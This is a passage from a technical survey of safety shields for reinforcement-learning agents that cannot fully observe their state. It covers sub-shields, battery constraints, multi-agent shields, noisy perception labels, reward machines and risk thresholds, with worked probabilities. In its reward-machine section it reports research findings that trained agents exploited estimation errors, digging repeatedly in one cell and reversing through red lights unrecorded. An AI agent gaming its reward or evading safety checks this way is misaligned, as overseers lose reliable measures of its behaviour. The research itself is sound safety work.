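The theorem does not rule out the agent getting stuck. In the icy row from the beginning, suppose the designer cuts the model between B and C. In the first part, C is a boundary state that isn't bad, and the sub-model assumes that the robot stays there, so the first sub-shield lets the robot go right from B. The second part contains C, D and the pit. Its sub-shield allows nothing in C, because every action there might eventually lead to the pit. No allowed run reaches the pit, as the theorem guarantees, but the robot is now on the ice with no allowed action. A single shield for the whole row would have stopped it in B. The agent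 can also get stuck when its support spans two parts and the sub-shields have no allowed action in common.

For reach-avoid specifications, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compute each part's sub-shield for all the states where the agent might enter that part. This prevents the problem at C if the computation succeeds for every such state, but their proof covers only avoid specifications.

| Environment | States in full model | Time for one shield | States in sub-model | Total time for sub-shields |
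|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | timed out | timed out | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim that their method can shield environments two orders of magnitude larger than other approaches can, but their published sizes don't show this. The largest model they solved with a single shield has 10,368 states. The largest one with a stated size that needed sub-shields has 49,235, less than five times as many. The 16 × 16 version of Evade, whose size isn't stated, would need about a million states to support the claim. Smaller versions grow from 4,232 states on a 6 × 6 grid to 16,391 on a 10 × 10 grid, which suggests it has far fewer. Sub-shields clearly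 let the method handle larger environments, but on this evidence the gain is smaller than claimed. They also divided the environments by hand, mostly by cutting grids into quadrants, and leave automatic division to future work.

### Agents that can run out of energy

A battery-powered robot needs a shield that keeps it from running out of charge. Including the charge level in the state multiplies the number of states by the battery's capacity, so *Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (Ajdarów, Brlej and Novotný, 2023) keeps the level separate. In its model, each action uses a certain amount of charge, some states are charging stations that refill the battery, and the agent can always read its charge level. For each support and action, the shield stores the lowest charge level at which the action is safe.

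Their specification also requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one, and the plain support construction gives a wrong answer for this requirement. In their example, a robot starts in s and moves to p or q, which it cannot tell apart. It then has two actions. One leads from p to charging station r and from q to charging station t, and the other does the reverse. The robot cannot tell the stations apart either. From r, each attempt to reach the goal succeeds with probability one half and otherwise leaves the robot in r. The robot cannot leave t.

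The robot cannot tell which action is right, so it always risks ending up in t, and no policy reaches the goal with probability one. In an MDP made of supports, however, the robot goes from {s} to {p, q} and then to {r, t}, from where the next support is either {goal} or {r, t} again. If both outcomes have a fixed positive probability, a robot that keeps trying must eventually succeed. This conclusion is wrong because a robot in t can never reach the goal. For a reach-avoid specification, each state in the support therefore needs its own path to the goal, and it is not enough that one support can lead to the next. Avoid specifications don't have this problem, because a single bad state makes the whole support bad.

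Ajdarów and colleagues add a token to each support. The token marks one of the support's states as a guess at the true state and follows that state's transitions. A token in t never reaches the goal. But the token creates a new problem, because an algorithm for fully observable models lets the policy depend on it. Such an algorithm finds a policy that chooses one action when the token is in p and the other when it is in q, which the real robot cannot do.

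The algorithm solves this by pruning. If some token in a charging support has no safe way of reaching the goal, the algorithm removes the support's ability to recharge the battery, whichever state the token is in. It then recomputes the charge levels and repeats the process until nothing changes. In the example, {r, t} stops being a charging station. By assumption, the agent cannot go on forever without using energy, so a robot that waits there may now run out of energy, and the algorithm rejects every policy that leads there. The resulting shield is exact. It prevents the agent from running out of energy or losing the ability to reach the goal with certainty, and it permits every policy that meets both requirements. The running time is still exponential in the number of states, but only polynomial in the number of digits in the battery's capacity.

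The tests used POMCP with and without the shield, with 100 runs for each of the larger tasks. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, the unshielded planner avoided running out of energy in 61 per cent of runs on an 8 × 8 grid and 6 per cent on a 20 × 20 grid. The shielded planner never ran out, and it reached the goal in 98 per cent of runs on the smaller grid and 87 per cent on the larger one. The comparison somewhat favours the shield because plain POMCP does not take charge levels into account, although Ajdarów and colleagues penalised it for running out of energy.

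On a map of Manhattan with an electric car, the unshielded planner reached the goal 56 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent with the shield. It took a quick route with a small risk of running out of charge, which happened in one run out of a hundred. The model has 22,434 states, but its shield took 65 seconds to compute. The car's position is observed, and the only uncertainty is whether traffic is low, medium or at its peak. Each observation therefore corresponds to three states and has at most 7 supports, which gives at most about 52,000 supports across the 7,478 observations.

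### Several agents with separate views

With several agents, whether one agent's action is safe may depend on what the others do. If two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, each can safely enter it only if the other stays put. Robots that cannot communicate need local shields that keep every combination of individually allowed actions safe, for example by letting only one of them enter. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), the designer describes safe behaviour for the whole group in a small formal language. A compiler turns this description into a finite-state machine for the group and then into one machine per agent, which tracks all the group states consistent with that agent's own observations. Because these machines have memory, they can guide even agents that see nothing, by taking them through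 a fixed sequence of safe positions. When two agents moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid, 73 per cent of unshielded runs ended in a collision. With the local shields none did, but agents with poorer vision reached their targets less often. Under the less restrictive of two shields, both agents reached their targets in 93 per cent of runs if they could see two cells in each direction, but in only 30 per cent if they were blind. Blind agents also got stuck in 33 per cent of runs. A more cautious shield never left them stuck but often kept them where they were, and they reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs.

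### Learning with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested how shields affect learning in six grid environments:

- **Obstacle:** the agent crosses a field of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it.
- **Refuel:** a rover has to reach the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy.
- **Rocks:** the agent collects valuable rocks and has to test them to avoid dangerous ones.
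- **Evade:** the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and can scan the grid instead of moving.
- **Avoid:** the agent keeps its distance from robots that patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds.
- **Intercept:** the agent has to catch a robot before it leaves through one of two exits.

The agents received most of their reward only when they completed the task. Carr and colleagues trained them with five deep reinforcement-learning algorithms: REINFORCE, deep Q-networks (DQN), double DQN, proximal policy optimization and a version of soft actor-critic with a memory layer. They reported REINFORCE's average number of violations across the six environments. The last two rows are for agents that started with a shield and later lost it.

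| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

These numbers must be totals over the 5,000 episodes, not violations per episode as the paper's caption says, because an agent can violate the specification only once in an episode. The unshielded agents therefore failed in about 63 per cent of their training episodes. The theorem predicts the zeros in the second row, since the shields came from correct models of the test environments.

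The shielded agents also tended to learn faster. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it cannot crash, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. It therefore receives the reward for success from the start, while an unshielded agent mostly crashes. Algorithms other than REINFORCE also learned faster with a shield, although DQN and double DQN still had trouble finding the best policy in Intercept.

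The benefit was small in Evade. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and 8 per cent with one, so rewards remained rare. The shield seldom restricted the agent, and the actions it blocked often carried a very low risk of collision. An unshielded agent that took them was rarely caught and earned about as much reward as a shielded one.

In Refuel, the shield lowered performance when episodes were very short. An unshielded rover could often reach the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while a shielded rover had to turn back and recharge, so it ran out of time. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes because the shielded rover could keep trying until its moves happened to take it far enough.

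Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu compared a single shield with sub-shields in four of these environments. Neither approach allowed any violations. During training, agents with a single shield succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, those with sub-shields in 75 per cent and unshielded agents in 25 per cent. After training, the rates were 95, 95 and 40 per cent. The violation counts for unshielded agents are identical to those in the earlier paper, even though that paper averaged over six environments, so these counts are probably not an independent replication.

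### Why a state estimate does not make exploration safe

Carr and colleagues gave some of their agents, with or without a shield, the belief support as an additional input, so these agents didn't have to learn what to remember. If an early signal determines which action is right much later, the support still contains that information at that point. In Obstacle, shielded REINFORCE agents without this input took roughly 2,000 episodes to learn how observations relate to possible positions and future rewards, and those with it learned much faster.

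An estimate can also make the agent somewhat safer. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is safe unless there is a gas leak. An agent that can distinguish the two situations learns more easily when to leave the switch alone. But without a shield, it still has to cause an explosion to learn that the switch is dangerous during a leak.

Even an agent that has learned about a danger may risk it for reward. In one Obstacle run, an unshielded DQN agent estimated the value of going south at 784 and the value of going west, the next best action, at 733. Going south was a good move from most of the positions the agent might have been in, but could lead to a trap from the others. The agent went south twice and crashed. A belief-support shield blocks such a move, however unlikely it is that the agent is in a dangerous position.

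Carr and colleagues also gave an unshielded agent the observation, the support and the list of actions that the shield would have allowed. This agent still learned much less well in Obstacle than a shielded agent that received only the observation. The unshielded agent was free to ignore this extra information, and first had to learn from experience what the list meant.

### Removing the shield after training

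A shield may be stricter than its designer would like, so Carr and colleagues tested whether an agent can do without it after 1,000 training episodes. They removed the shield from some agents all at once. For others, they gradually lowered the probability that the shield was active at each step from one to zero. Violations were common after sudden removal because the agents had never tried the blocked actions and still had to learn to avoid them. With gradual removal, agents occasionally tried these actions, received the penalty and adjusted, while the shield still prevented most accidents. Their rewards stayed close to those of agents that kept the shield.

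The guarantee no longer holds once the shield has any positive probability of being inactive, because the theorem covers only policies that never take a blocked action, and an exploring agent has some chance of taking one. The agent learned partly from the 27 violations during gradual removal. The 5 violations afterwards give a measured error rate for the test environments and do not bound the risk elsewhere. If they also come from 5,000 episodes, the rate is 0.1 per cent per episode, which would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent episodes.

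Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield only where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. They add that removal could make it easier to formally verify the trained network, since the analysis would not have to include the shield. Such a proof could restore a guarantee, but each trained network would need its own proof.

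## What breaks in the guarantee when the labels are sometimes wrong?

A shield that is always on can still let an agent cause an accident if its labels are wrong, because a missed hazard can lead the shield to rule out the true state.

### The step of the proof that fails

The safety proof for a full-observation shield relies on the fact that every allowed action from a state in the winning region leads only to states in that region, none of which is bad.

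Let s be the true state and ŝ the state that the shield infers from learned labels. The shield looks up the actions allowed in ŝ, but the agent acts in s. When a wrong label makes them differ, the step in the guarantee no longer holds, because it assumes that the agent acts in the state the shield checked. An action that keeps the agent in the winning region from ŝ may take it out of that region from s.

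The proof still holds for the estimated state ŝ, as long as ŝ changes only in ways the model permits. The shield therefore guarantees safety only according to the estimated labels. Wrong labels can break even this weaker guarantee. Suppose that in the model, a crossing never becomes blocked while the robot is on it, but the network outputs "blocked" when the robot is halfway across. The estimated state is now a collision, which the shield could not have prevented. A log of the learned labels can therefore include violations that never happened and omit real ones.

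The proof still holds for s despite a labelling error if the shield would also allow in s every action it allows in ŝ. A false alarm usually meets this condition because it only removes allowed actions. A missed hazard violates it because the shield then allows an unsafe action.

False alarms reduce performance instead. The agent takes unnecessary detours or waits, and it gets stuck if the list of allowed actions becomes empty. Suppose a robot stands on a railway track with an exit on either side, and the network wrongly labels both exits "blocked". Staying is unsafe because a train may come, so the shield allows no action at all. If the fallback is to brake, the robot stays on the track, and the false alarm has put it in danger.

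A wrong detection can be a missed hazard or a false alarm, depending on the rule. Detecting an obstacle that isn't there is a false alarm, but detecting a green light that isn't there is a missed hazard if the rule allows the robot to enter on green.

Normative supervisors, which filter an agent's actions by checking them against encoded norms, depend on labels in the same way. For example, a norm may require the agent to stop when a pedestrian is on the crossing. The supervisor can derive this obligation only if it receives the label "pedestrian", so if the label is missing, it can't use the norm to block the agent from driving on, however carefully the norm is written.

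### A crossing and a fallible classifier

Suppose that each time a robot arrives at a crossing, the crossing is blocked with probability 0.3. A classifier outputs "clear" 95 per cent of the time when the crossing is clear and 2 per cent of the time when it is blocked. The shield allows "go" only after the output "clear", and the robot collides if it goes while the crossing is blocked. In 1,000 arrivals, the expected numbers are as follows.

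| Crossing | Output "clear" | Output "blocked" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Blocked | 6 | 294 | 300 |

The robot enters 671 times and collides 6 times, so the chance that a crossing labelled "clear" is blocked is 6/671, or about 0.9 per cent. In the 35 false alarms, the robot waits even though the crossing is clear.

A risk of 0.9 per cent may seem small for one decision, but it builds up over a run. If the robot enters 100 crossings on a "clear" output and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

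1 − (1 − 0.0089)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59.

To bring this down to 1 per cent, the classifier could miss only about one blocked crossing in 4,500, instead of one in 50.

The risk also depends on how often crossings are blocked. At a busier crossing that is blocked 90 per cent of the time, there is still a 16 per cent chance of a blockage when the same classifier outputs "clear". A shield that receives only that label treats the two crossings alike.

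### Why a second reading may not help

An obvious remedy is to require two "clear" outputs before the robot goes. If the errors are independent, the classifier misses a blockage twice in a row with probability 0.02 · 0.02 = 0.0004. The chance of a blockage after two "clear" outputs is then

0.3 · 0.0004 / (0.3 · 0.0004 + 0.7 · 0.95²) ≈ 0.0002,

or about 0.02 per cent. Over 100 crossings, the risk of a collision falls from 59 to about 2 per cent. The price is more waiting, since the robot now hesitates at nearly 10 per cent of clear crossings instead of 5.

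But errors often have a cause that persists. If low sun hides an obstacle in one image, it probably hides it in the next image too. If the second output always repeats the first, it adds no information, and the risk stays at 0.9 per cent. If only one missed hazard in ten has a lasting cause and the rest are independent, the risk after two "clear" outputs is 0.11 per cent, about six times what it would be if all errors were independent.

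Independent errors can also be worse than repeated ones. Suppose the robot waits at a blocked crossing, takes a new reading every second and goes as soon as it gets one "clear". If the crossing stays blocked for a minute and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "clear" in 60 readings is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 per cent. If the errors repeat, the chance stays at 2 per cent. A learning agent has an incentive to find this strategy, because it earns its reward only by getting across.

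To combine several readings, a designer therefore has to know how their errors depend on each other, which cannot be determined from the error rate for single images.

### Why tracking every possible state no longer helps

A belief-support shield could treat the classifier's outputs as observations. The support starts as {clear, blocked}. The classifier labels a blocked crossing "clear" with probability 0.02 and can also label a clear crossing "blocked", so neither output removes a state from the support.

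The support stays {clear, blocked} no matter how many "clear" outputs arrive. Since "go" could cause a collision from this support, the shield never allows it, so the robot stays safe but never crosses.

The same happens in any model where every state can produce every output. The condition O(z | s′) > 0 is then always true, and the update simplifies to

B′ = {s′ : P(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B}.

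The formula no longer contains the observation z, so the support depends only on the actions. The robot can still do whatever is safe without looking, such as driving left in the corridor until it must be at the wall, but it can never use an observation to rule out a danger.

Fallible perception does not always have this effect. If a position sensor is never wrong by more than one cell, the shield can still exclude every cell more than one away from the reading. The effect occurs when a classifier can confuse any two states, and with camera images it is hard to be certain that a given confusion will never happen.

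A designer can get the robot moving again by treating rare errors as impossible. If the model sets the probability of "clear" at a blocked crossing to zero, a "clear" output reduces the support to {clear}, and the shield allows "go". But the theorem for belief-support shields does not cover a model that leaves out a possible observation, and the robot again has a 59 per cent chance of a collision in 100 crossings.

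Testing cannot justify assuming an error rate of zero either. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent would still make no mistakes on 1,000 independent images of blocked crossings about 5 per cent of the time. At that error rate, the risk over 100 crossings is about 13 per cent. A shield that takes the size of the probabilities into account can move without ignoring errors, but it then allows some risk.

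### How one false label corrupts a rule with memory

A wrong label at the crossing affects only the next decision. If the specification refers to the past, a wrong label can affect decisions for much longer, because the error can remain in the state of the shield's automaton.

A shield might enforce the rule "do not enter the yard until the guard has given permission". Its automaton moves from a "no permission yet" state to a "permission given" state when it reads the label "permission". If the network detects a signal that the guard never gave, the automaton moves to "permission given" and stays there. The shield will then allow the robot into the yard for the rest of the run, even if every later label is correct. If the network has a 1 per cent chance of making this error at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one such error within 100 steps is 63 per cent.

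Some rules can also make the effect of a false alarm permanent. For example, under the rule "once a fault has occurred, stay in the depot", a single false "fault" label keeps the robot there permanently.

A wrong label affects some rules only temporarily. The automaton for the hot-water valve only has to count the last three seconds, so if a wrong label resets the count, three seconds of correct labels restore it. Wrong labels do the most lasting harm to rules that contain "until", "once" or "never again".

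### Reward machines with noisy labels

Researchers have studied this kind of memory error mainly in reward machines. These are automata that read labels and give rewards, for example when an agent collects a package and then brings it home. The agent uses the machine's state as a summary of its progress. A shield's automaton reads labels in the same way, so it can make the same errors.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, treat the machine's state as hidden. They show that learning with uncertain labels is equivalent to solving a POMDP in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the machine. Their agents have to estimate the machine's state, and they compare three ways of doing so:

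- **Naive:** at each step, the agent takes the model's best guess at the labels as true and moves the machine accordingly.
- **Independent belief updating:** the agent keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the label probabilities, as if the errors at different steps were independent.
- **Temporal dependency modelling:** a neural network with memory estimates the machine's state directly from the whole history, so it can learn how errors at different steps are connected.

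In one task, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The naive method treats a 60 per cent belief that a cell contains gold as certainty. If the cell actually contains pyrite, the robot still digs there and leaves with nothing of value.

Independent updating fails differently. Let b be the current probability that the robot has gold, and p the probability that the present cell contains it. After each dig, the method computes

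b_new = b + (1 − b) · p.

With p = 0.3, the estimated probability of having found gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two, and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs in the same cell. After ten digs it is 97 per cent. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The trained robot exploited this error by digging repeatedly in the same place.

The formula's second defect is that b can never fall. Li and colleagues prove with a small example that independent updating can be wrong even with the best possible label probabilities. In the example, an agent first has reason to assign a probability of 0.5 to an event having occurred, then receives an observation that proves it has not. The correct probability is now zero, but the method cannot go below 0.5. In the yard example, a shield that updated this way could not withdraw a mistaken permission, even after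 clear evidence that the guard never gave one.

Two further tasks take place in small grid worlds with image observations. In Traffic Light, the agent drives through an intersection to fetch a package and receives a delayed penalty if it runs a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light while reversing. In Kitchen, a robot must make sure three chores are done, but it can check them only from inside the kitchen. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already at the start. The three methods produced the following behaviour.

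| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and leaves | digs repeatedly in the same cell | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | goes in and does the chores | wanders about outside | goes in and does the chores |

The Traffic Light result is the most worrying for safety. The light is red less than half the time, so an agent that cannot see it does best to guess "not red". The naive method therefore records no violation whenever the agent reverses through the light, and the agent learned to do this. A shield that relied on the same guess would have allowed all of these crossings.

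In Kitchen, the naive method's errors are harmless. Its best guess is that no chore is done, which is often wrong but sends the robot inside to look. After t steps, independent updating gives each chore a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ of having been done at some point. That probability reaches 98 per cent after ten steps outside, so the robot has no reason to go in.

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, varied the size of the errors in the mining task. Taking the most likely label as true worked well while the errors were small, but failed once they were large enough to misclassify a single square. Independent updating did poorly overall. A variant that stopped repeated digs in a square from raising the estimate was much more robust, which supports the explanation that correlated errors caused the poor performance.

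In the 2024 experiments, an agent using temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast and as well as one that received the true labels. An agent with memory but no access to the machine's structure made little progress. For Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the label models on new data, so a lack of examples alone does not explain the failures there. They also found that GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, labelled Traffic Light nearly as well as a model trained for the task, but it too cannot label a light that is out of view.

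### Learning the rule itself from noisy labels

The agents in these experiments know the reward machine and have to work out its state. Learning the machine as well is harder. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called Prob-IRM. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended it to continuous environments and tested it more widely.

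Prob-IRM starts by working out how far to trust each detection. In the 2026 paper's example, an agent moves on a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. When the sensor detects coffee, the probability that coffee is really there is

0.99 · (2/108) / (0.99 · (2/108) + 0.01 · (106/108)) ≈ 0.65.

About a third of the coffee detections are false, because the sensor can go wrong in so many cells without coffee. When it detects nothing, the probability of coffee is only about 0.0002.

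A hazard sensor with the same figures would be reliable when it reports "clear" but unreliable when it raises an alarm. A shield that counts a hazard as present only if its probability exceeds a fixed threshold of 0.7 would ignore every alarm from this sensor, even though the sensor is 99 per cent accurate.

Parać and colleagues saw this all-or-nothing effect in their tests. When a detection was genuine with probability 0.8, agents with a threshold of 0.7 learned well, while agents with a threshold of 0.9 learned nothing because they discarded every detection. The lower threshold accepted every detection, and the learning algorithm tolerated the false ones. The paper's statement that this threshold identifies every proposition correctly cannot be literally true if one detection in five is false.

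To learn the machine, Prob-IRM uses the label probabilities to draw several possible label sequences for each episode. A logic-based learning program then searches for a simple machine that explains most of these sequences. The program can leave unlikely sequences unexplained, so a few wrong labels need not distort the machine. Meanwhile, the agent tracks the machine's state by independent updating and learns a new machine if the current one predicts episode outcomes badly.

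Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with ISA, an earlier method that assumes all labels are correct. In the main tests on the grid, only the sensors for the first step of the task were noisy, and a detection was genuine with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. ISA did well without noise and much worse with it. When the task was to visit four places in order, ISA failed to learn at either noise level. Prob-IRM solved this task at 0.9 but did less well at 0.8, where one set of maps was especially difficult. Even the 0.8 level requires an accurate sensor. By the formula above, the coffee sensor would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time for its detections to be genuine with that probability.

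Longer rules were harder to learn. At the 0.8 level, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, worse on four and very badly on five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without a label error shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer. If each required detection is right with probability 0.8, three detections are all right 51 per cent of the time, and five only 33 per cent.

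Giving agents the correct rule did not solve the problem either. When all three sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a perfect hand-written machine did worse than those that had learned one. At every step there was a small probability that the machine had wrongly moved to "task complete", and these probabilities added up until episodes ended too early. The learned machine happened to accumulate them more slowly. For example, if the 0.99 coffee sensor detects nothing for 500 steps, independent updating still arrives at a 9 per cent probability that the agent has collected coffee.

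### From rewards to safety

Wrong labels corrupt a shield's automaton in the same ways as one that gives rewards, since the errors don't depend on what the automaton is used for. The remedies carry over less well because these experiments measure average reward, which can be nearly perfect even if the agent causes an accident in one episode out of a hundred. Neither group proves a limit on the probability of a violation.

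Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given an ideal label model, it would compute the correct probabilities for every history. Their method, temporal dependency modelling, is the only one of the three that is consistent in every POMDP. Consistency does not bound the error of a network trained on finite data, and they warn that the network may do badly on events that are rare in its training data. In a safety application, those events are likely to include accidents.

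Both groups also rely on ground truth during training. Li and colleagues give their agents the true rewards, and Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure. A simulator can provide this information. A real robot could learn from true failures only by failing, but a shield is supposed to prevent failures from the first step of training.

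A shield may also be worse off than these agents if it receives only the labels, because it then has no original observations with which to correct them. Li and colleagues prove that the choice of label model does not change the best policy an agent could follow, since the agent still has those observations and can in principle correct the labels.

In a test closer to a real perception system, Parac and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The average was 0.94 for the coffee machine and 0.95 for the mail, but only 0.59 for the decorations, which the agent has to avoid. With these labels, agents given a perfect hand-written machine fell short of the best performance,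 and agents that learned the machine did slightly worse.

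## Can a shield act on how likely danger is?

A shield can account for likelihood if it tracks the whole belief and not only the belief support. At the crossing, it can then let the robot cross after a "clear" output, even though the crossing may still be blocked. This carries some risk, so the designer needs a way to limit it. One design blocks an action when its probability of being unsafe, given the belief, is too high. Another keeps every action available but makes the agent less likely to choose dangerous ones.

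### A threshold on the belief

Scarbro and Mangal start from a full-observation shield Ω, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state. Under a belief b, the probability that Ω would allow action a is

φ(a, b) = Σ b(s), summed over all states s in which Ω allows a.

The belief-threshold shield allows action a if φ(a, b) ≥ β, where the designer chooses β. At the crossing, Ω allows "go" only if the way is clear, so φ(go, b) is the probability that it is clear.

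The classifier from the crossing example outputs "clear" at 95 per cent of clear crossings and 2 per cent of blocked ones. Thirty per cent of crossings are blocked. If the classifier's errors are independent, the shields treat "go" as follows.

| Outputs so far | Probability that the crossing is clear | Belief-support shield | β = 0.99 | β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
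| clear | 0.991 | blocks | allows | blocks |
| clear, clear | 0.9998 | blocks | allows | blocks |
| clear, clear, clear | 0.999996 | blocks | allows | allows |
| blocked, clear | 0.85 | blocks | blocks | blocks |

The belief support is {clear, blocked} in every row. A belief-support shield therefore treats a 30 per cent chance of a blockage the same as a chance of four in a million.

The belief also contains information that the latest label lacks. At the busier crossing, which is blocked 90 per cent of the time, one "clear" output raises the probability of a clear crossing to only 84 per cent. A shield with β = 0.99 makes the robot wait for a second "clear", which raises the probability to 99.6 per cent.

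Waiting for a false "clear" also helps the robot much less. A shield that used only the latest label had a 70 per cent chance of letting it onto a blocked crossing within a minute. With β = 0.99 the chance is about 2 per cent, however long the robot waits, because the shield weighs each correct "blocked" output against the next false "clear".

The accuracy of these figures depends on the model behind the belief. If the classifier repeats its errors, as in low sun, the update still treats a second "clear" as new evidence, and the shield computes a 0.02 per cent chance of a blockage when the real chance is 0.9 per cent. A designer can correct this by adding lighting to the state, so that "blocked in low sun" has its own error rate. The error rates are usually estimates, which adds further uncertainty.

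### What the threshold leaves out

The threshold β applies to each step, so the probability that a whole run is safe can be much lower. In Scarbro and Mangal's main construction, Ω allows an action if it keeps the agent inside a certified set of states at the next step with probability at least γ. The belief-threshold shield then guarantees that the agent stays in the set for that step with probability at least β · γ, or about 0.98 if both are 0.99. If the robot makes 100 crossings, each with a 1 per cent chance of being blocked, the risk of at least one collision is 63 per cent. Keeping that risk below 1 per cent requires a β of about 0.9999, and the robot then needs three "clear" outputs in a row before it may go.

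The rule also counts only whether Ω blocks the action, not how dangerous the action is. A 2 per cent chance that the robot is in a state where the action is just over Ω's limit lowers φ by the same amount as a 2 per cent chance that it is in a state where the action is certain to cause a crash.

A more serious gap is the assumption behind Ω that the agent will see the true state from the next step on. Entering the room with the two identical doors therefore has a φ of 1, so the robot is allowed in. Inside, each door has a φ of 0.5, so any β above 0.5 leaves the robot stuck. Even β = 1 does not reproduce the belief-support shield, which keeps the robot out of the room.

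Scarbro and Mangal accept this limitation because computing a shield directly over beliefs scales poorly. Building on Ω also lets a designer reuse any existing method for making full-observation shields.

An earlier planning method, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), tests the belief differently. Each rule sets constraints on the belief for a certain action. The shield allows the action if the belief meets those constraints or is close enough to one that does. If no action remains, the shield falls back on one that the designer has marked as safe.

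### Risk relative to the safest action

Choosing a threshold is hard even when the shield can see the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced shields that enforce safety with high probability. The researchers computed the risks of decisions in the part of the model that matters for safety, and tested the shields on Pac-Man and service robots. Learning took orders of magnitude fewer episodes with the shield.

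Their shields compare each action with the safest one available. In the form that Heck and colleagues give, the shield allows action a in state s if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ p(s),

where p(s) is again the lowest achievable risk from s, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. The agent never gets stuck, because the safest action always passes.

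However, this rule does not limit the risk over a whole run. In the icy row of cells, the robot slides towards the pit in one attempt out of ten. In cell D, next to the pit, going left has a risk of 0.110 and staying has a risk of 0.199. In cell C, the figures are 0.011 and 0.021. Staying is less than twice as risky as going left in both cells, so the shield allows it every time. A robot that starts in C and always stays will, with probability one, eventually slide into D and then into the pit, although a careful policy would have kept the risk at 1.1 per cent.

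Another problem is that even the safest action may be extremely dangerous. As Scarbro and colleagues point out, a relative threshold allows it anyway.

The rule fails in the opposite way when the lowest achievable risk is zero. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the shield allows no risk, whatever the value of δ. In Heck and colleagues' benchmarks, a policy with zero risk always existed, and the relative shield behaved exactly like an absolute one. They therefore also tested an additive version, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum.

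### An absolute threshold

Scarbro and colleagues compare the risk of every action with the same number λ. They prove that if the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The run must start in a safe state, and the agent must never get stuck. The theorem also assumes perfect perception.

The bound holds because the risk of an action includes the chance that it leads straight into a bad state, so that chance cannot exceed λ. The agent therefore survives each step with probability at least 1 − λ, and n steps with probability at least (1 − λ)ⁿ. The shield's lookahead, the number of steps over which it computes risks, does not appear in the formula because the argument uses only the next step.

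The bound is weak for long runs. With λ = 0.05, it is 40 per cent after 10 steps and 99.4 per cent after 100. To guarantee a risk of at most 1 per cent over 100 steps, λ has to be about 0.0001, and a shield that strict may block most useful actions.

The condition about getting stuck matters because an absolute threshold can rule out every action, as a threshold of 0.05 does in cell D. A short lookahead makes this worse. On a one-way track that ends in a pit, the shield lets the robot drive on until the pit comes within range, then blocks every action. Scarbro and colleagues show that with a fixed lookahead, this outcome is certain in some models. They suggest ending autonomous control at that point or handing over to a person. In their aircraft example, either a longer lookahead or a different λ made the stuck states unreachable.

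A similar bound holds without the condition if the shield computes risks over an unlimited future and takes the least risky action whenever it would otherwise be stuck. These fallback steps add nothing to the lowest risk the agent already faces. If p₀ is the lowest achievable risk at the start, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − λ)ⁿ.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

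A shield for absolute safety can prevent every violation and still never interfere with a safe policy. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that this combination is impossible in general once the specification allows some risk. They define the two properties as follows:

- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent brings, the shielded policy keeps the risk of the whole run within the limit.
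- **Strong permissiveness:** if the agent's policy already keeps within the limit, the shield never changes it.

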